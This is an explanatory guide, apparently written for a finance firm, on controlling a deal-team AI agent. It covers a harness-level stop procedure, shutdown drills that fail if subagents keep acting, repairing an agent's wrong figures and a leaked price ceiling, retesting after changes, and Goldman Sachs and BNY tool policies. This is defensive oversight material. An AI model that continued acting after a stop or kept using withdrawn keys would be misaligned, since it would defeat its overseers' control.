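Typing "stop" into the conversation is not enough, because the model may misread it, and a subagent may never receive it. The harness has to do the stopping. For the deal team's agent, the procedure might be:

1. Block every new tool call from the agent and its subagents, including calls that already have approval.
2. Cancel queued messages, pending approval requests and scheduled runs.
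3. Disable the agent's account in each system, close its open sessions and withdraw its keys.
4. Save the agent's notes, working files and current input before anyone deletes or restarts anything.
5. Ask each outside system whether it received an action that was under way when the stop began.

Some systems check only that a key is genuine and has not expired, so a one-hour key may keep working until the hour ends, even after the firm withdraws it. Step 3 therefore disables the account as well. If the firm suspects that someone has stolen a key, it should start with step 3, because a block in the harness does not stop a thief who uses the key elsewhere.

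A sudden stop can also leave work half done. The agent may have changed the earnings figure in one sheet of the valuation but not in the sheet that copies it, or uploaded a letter without its attachment. The associate should treat every file the agent had open as unreliable until someone checks it.

Anyone on the deal team should be able to stop the agent, but only a named supervisor should be able to restart it. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a late one, if people can finish the work by hand. The firm should practise stopping the agent and taking over its work before the agent gets access to outside systems. In a drill, a tester starts a long run with several subagents, presses stop and measures the time until the last tool call. The drill fails if the agent or any subagent acts after the permitted time, or if the team cannot then complete the task without the agent.

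### Repairing what the agent did

Repair starts with finding the first bad action in the log and listing everything that depended on it. Suppose the agent entered operating earnings of 19.5 million euros instead of 19 million. At nine times earnings, this overstates the company's value by 4.5 million. Restoring the spreadsheet corrects the cell, but the wrong figure may also be in a draft letter, a note to the buyer and the agent's memory. If it stays in memory, the agent may enter it again in the next run.

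Some actions need a second action to offset them. The firm can withdraw a non-binding offer or cancel an order for a company report, but the original offer or order stays on record, and the recipient may have already acted on it.

A message to an outsider can't be undone, since recall functions in email programs rarely work outside the sender's own organisation. If the agent had sent the buyer's price ceiling of 178 million euros to the seller's lawyers, the firm should:

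1. stop any further messages and confirm exactly what went out and to whom;
2. phone the lawyers, ask them to stop reading, delete the message and not pass it on, and confirm the request in writing;
3. tell the buyer the same day, even if the lawyers have agreed;
4. inform the compliance team, which decides whether anyone else needs to know;
5. help the buyer decide how to bid on the assumption that the seller knows the ceiling.

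The American Bar Association's model conduct rules require a lawyer who receives a document sent by mistake to notify the sender promptly, but they do not themselves require the lawyer to delete it. Under the EU's market abuse rules, the buyer may also have to publish inside information if it reached someone with no duty to keep it confidential.

The buyer's next bid is harder to repair. Setting a new ceiling might restore some uncertainty, but the board should not pay more than the company is worth just to conceal a leak. The board could also ask for final sealed bids, if the seller agrees, or withdraw. The firm may have to compensate the buyer, and the firm's log will be important evidence of what went wrong.

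Once the agent is working again, the tester should add the incident to the replay set. The agent returns to the stage given in the release table and must qualify again for each later stage.

### Retesting after a change

A clean record belongs to one combination of model, tools, instructions and settings. A new model may follow a skill differently, a new tool may open another route to the data room, and one changed sentence in a prompt may affect work that has nothing to do with it. Every such change therefore needs a retest, although its size can vary:

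| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Wording of a prompt or skill | The full replay set |
| New or updated tool or connector | Access tests, the full replay set and a shutdown drill |
| New model, or a new set-up of subagents | All of these, followed by shadow mode on a live deal |

To judge a change to an agent, the tester should give the old and new versions the same tasks and read every case in which one succeeded and the other failed. Total failures are a poor guide, because a rise from 2 failures in 100 tasks to 5 could easily be chance. Three new failures that all involve missed exceptions are a better warning than the higher total.

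The firm also needs to know when a change has happened. It should use a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, save a copy of all settings, and compare the live settings with that copy daily. Vendors change defaults, as Anthropic did when it switched on delegation to subagents in its hosted service. The firm should keep the old version available in case the new one fails. But vendors eventually retire old models, so the firm should start testing a replacement well before the retirement date.

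### Goldman Sachs and BNY

Goldman Sachs withdrew some AI tools from most of its bankers and traders in autumn 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, reports that an internal policy updated in October limited Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools to engineers, though "strats", the bank's quantitative developers, also kept access. In July, the bank's technology chief, Marco Argenti, had praised staff outside the technology department for building software with AI.

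According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026), the bank said it withdrew the tools for reasons of productivity and risk management. Cornelißen finds this explanation unconvincing and suspects that the real problem was the bank's rules and training. Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading and produce text and charts, and that work became slower because there was no internal replacement.

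BNY limits where staff build their AI tools. It has more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on Eliza, a central platform with its own controls. Goldman instead restricts who may use the most powerful tools. PYMNTS reports that MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code, and that Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they submit.

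These policies mostly concern building software, and neither Goldman's restriction nor BNY's number of solutions is evidence of how many errors their staff's tools made. Goldman may have had good reasons that it did not publish. BNY's approach is more promising for agents that work on deals because a central platform gives the firm one place to test new versions, keep logs and stop an agent. However, one bad setting on the platform could affect every team.

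Goldman's experience is a reason to plan how to withdraw a tool before people depend on it. The invented firm could remove its agent's access to email and still let the associate use the agent for drafts. It should also keep a list of the spreadsheets and programs the agent has built, with a person responsible for each, because the team may still rely on them after the agent is withdrawn.
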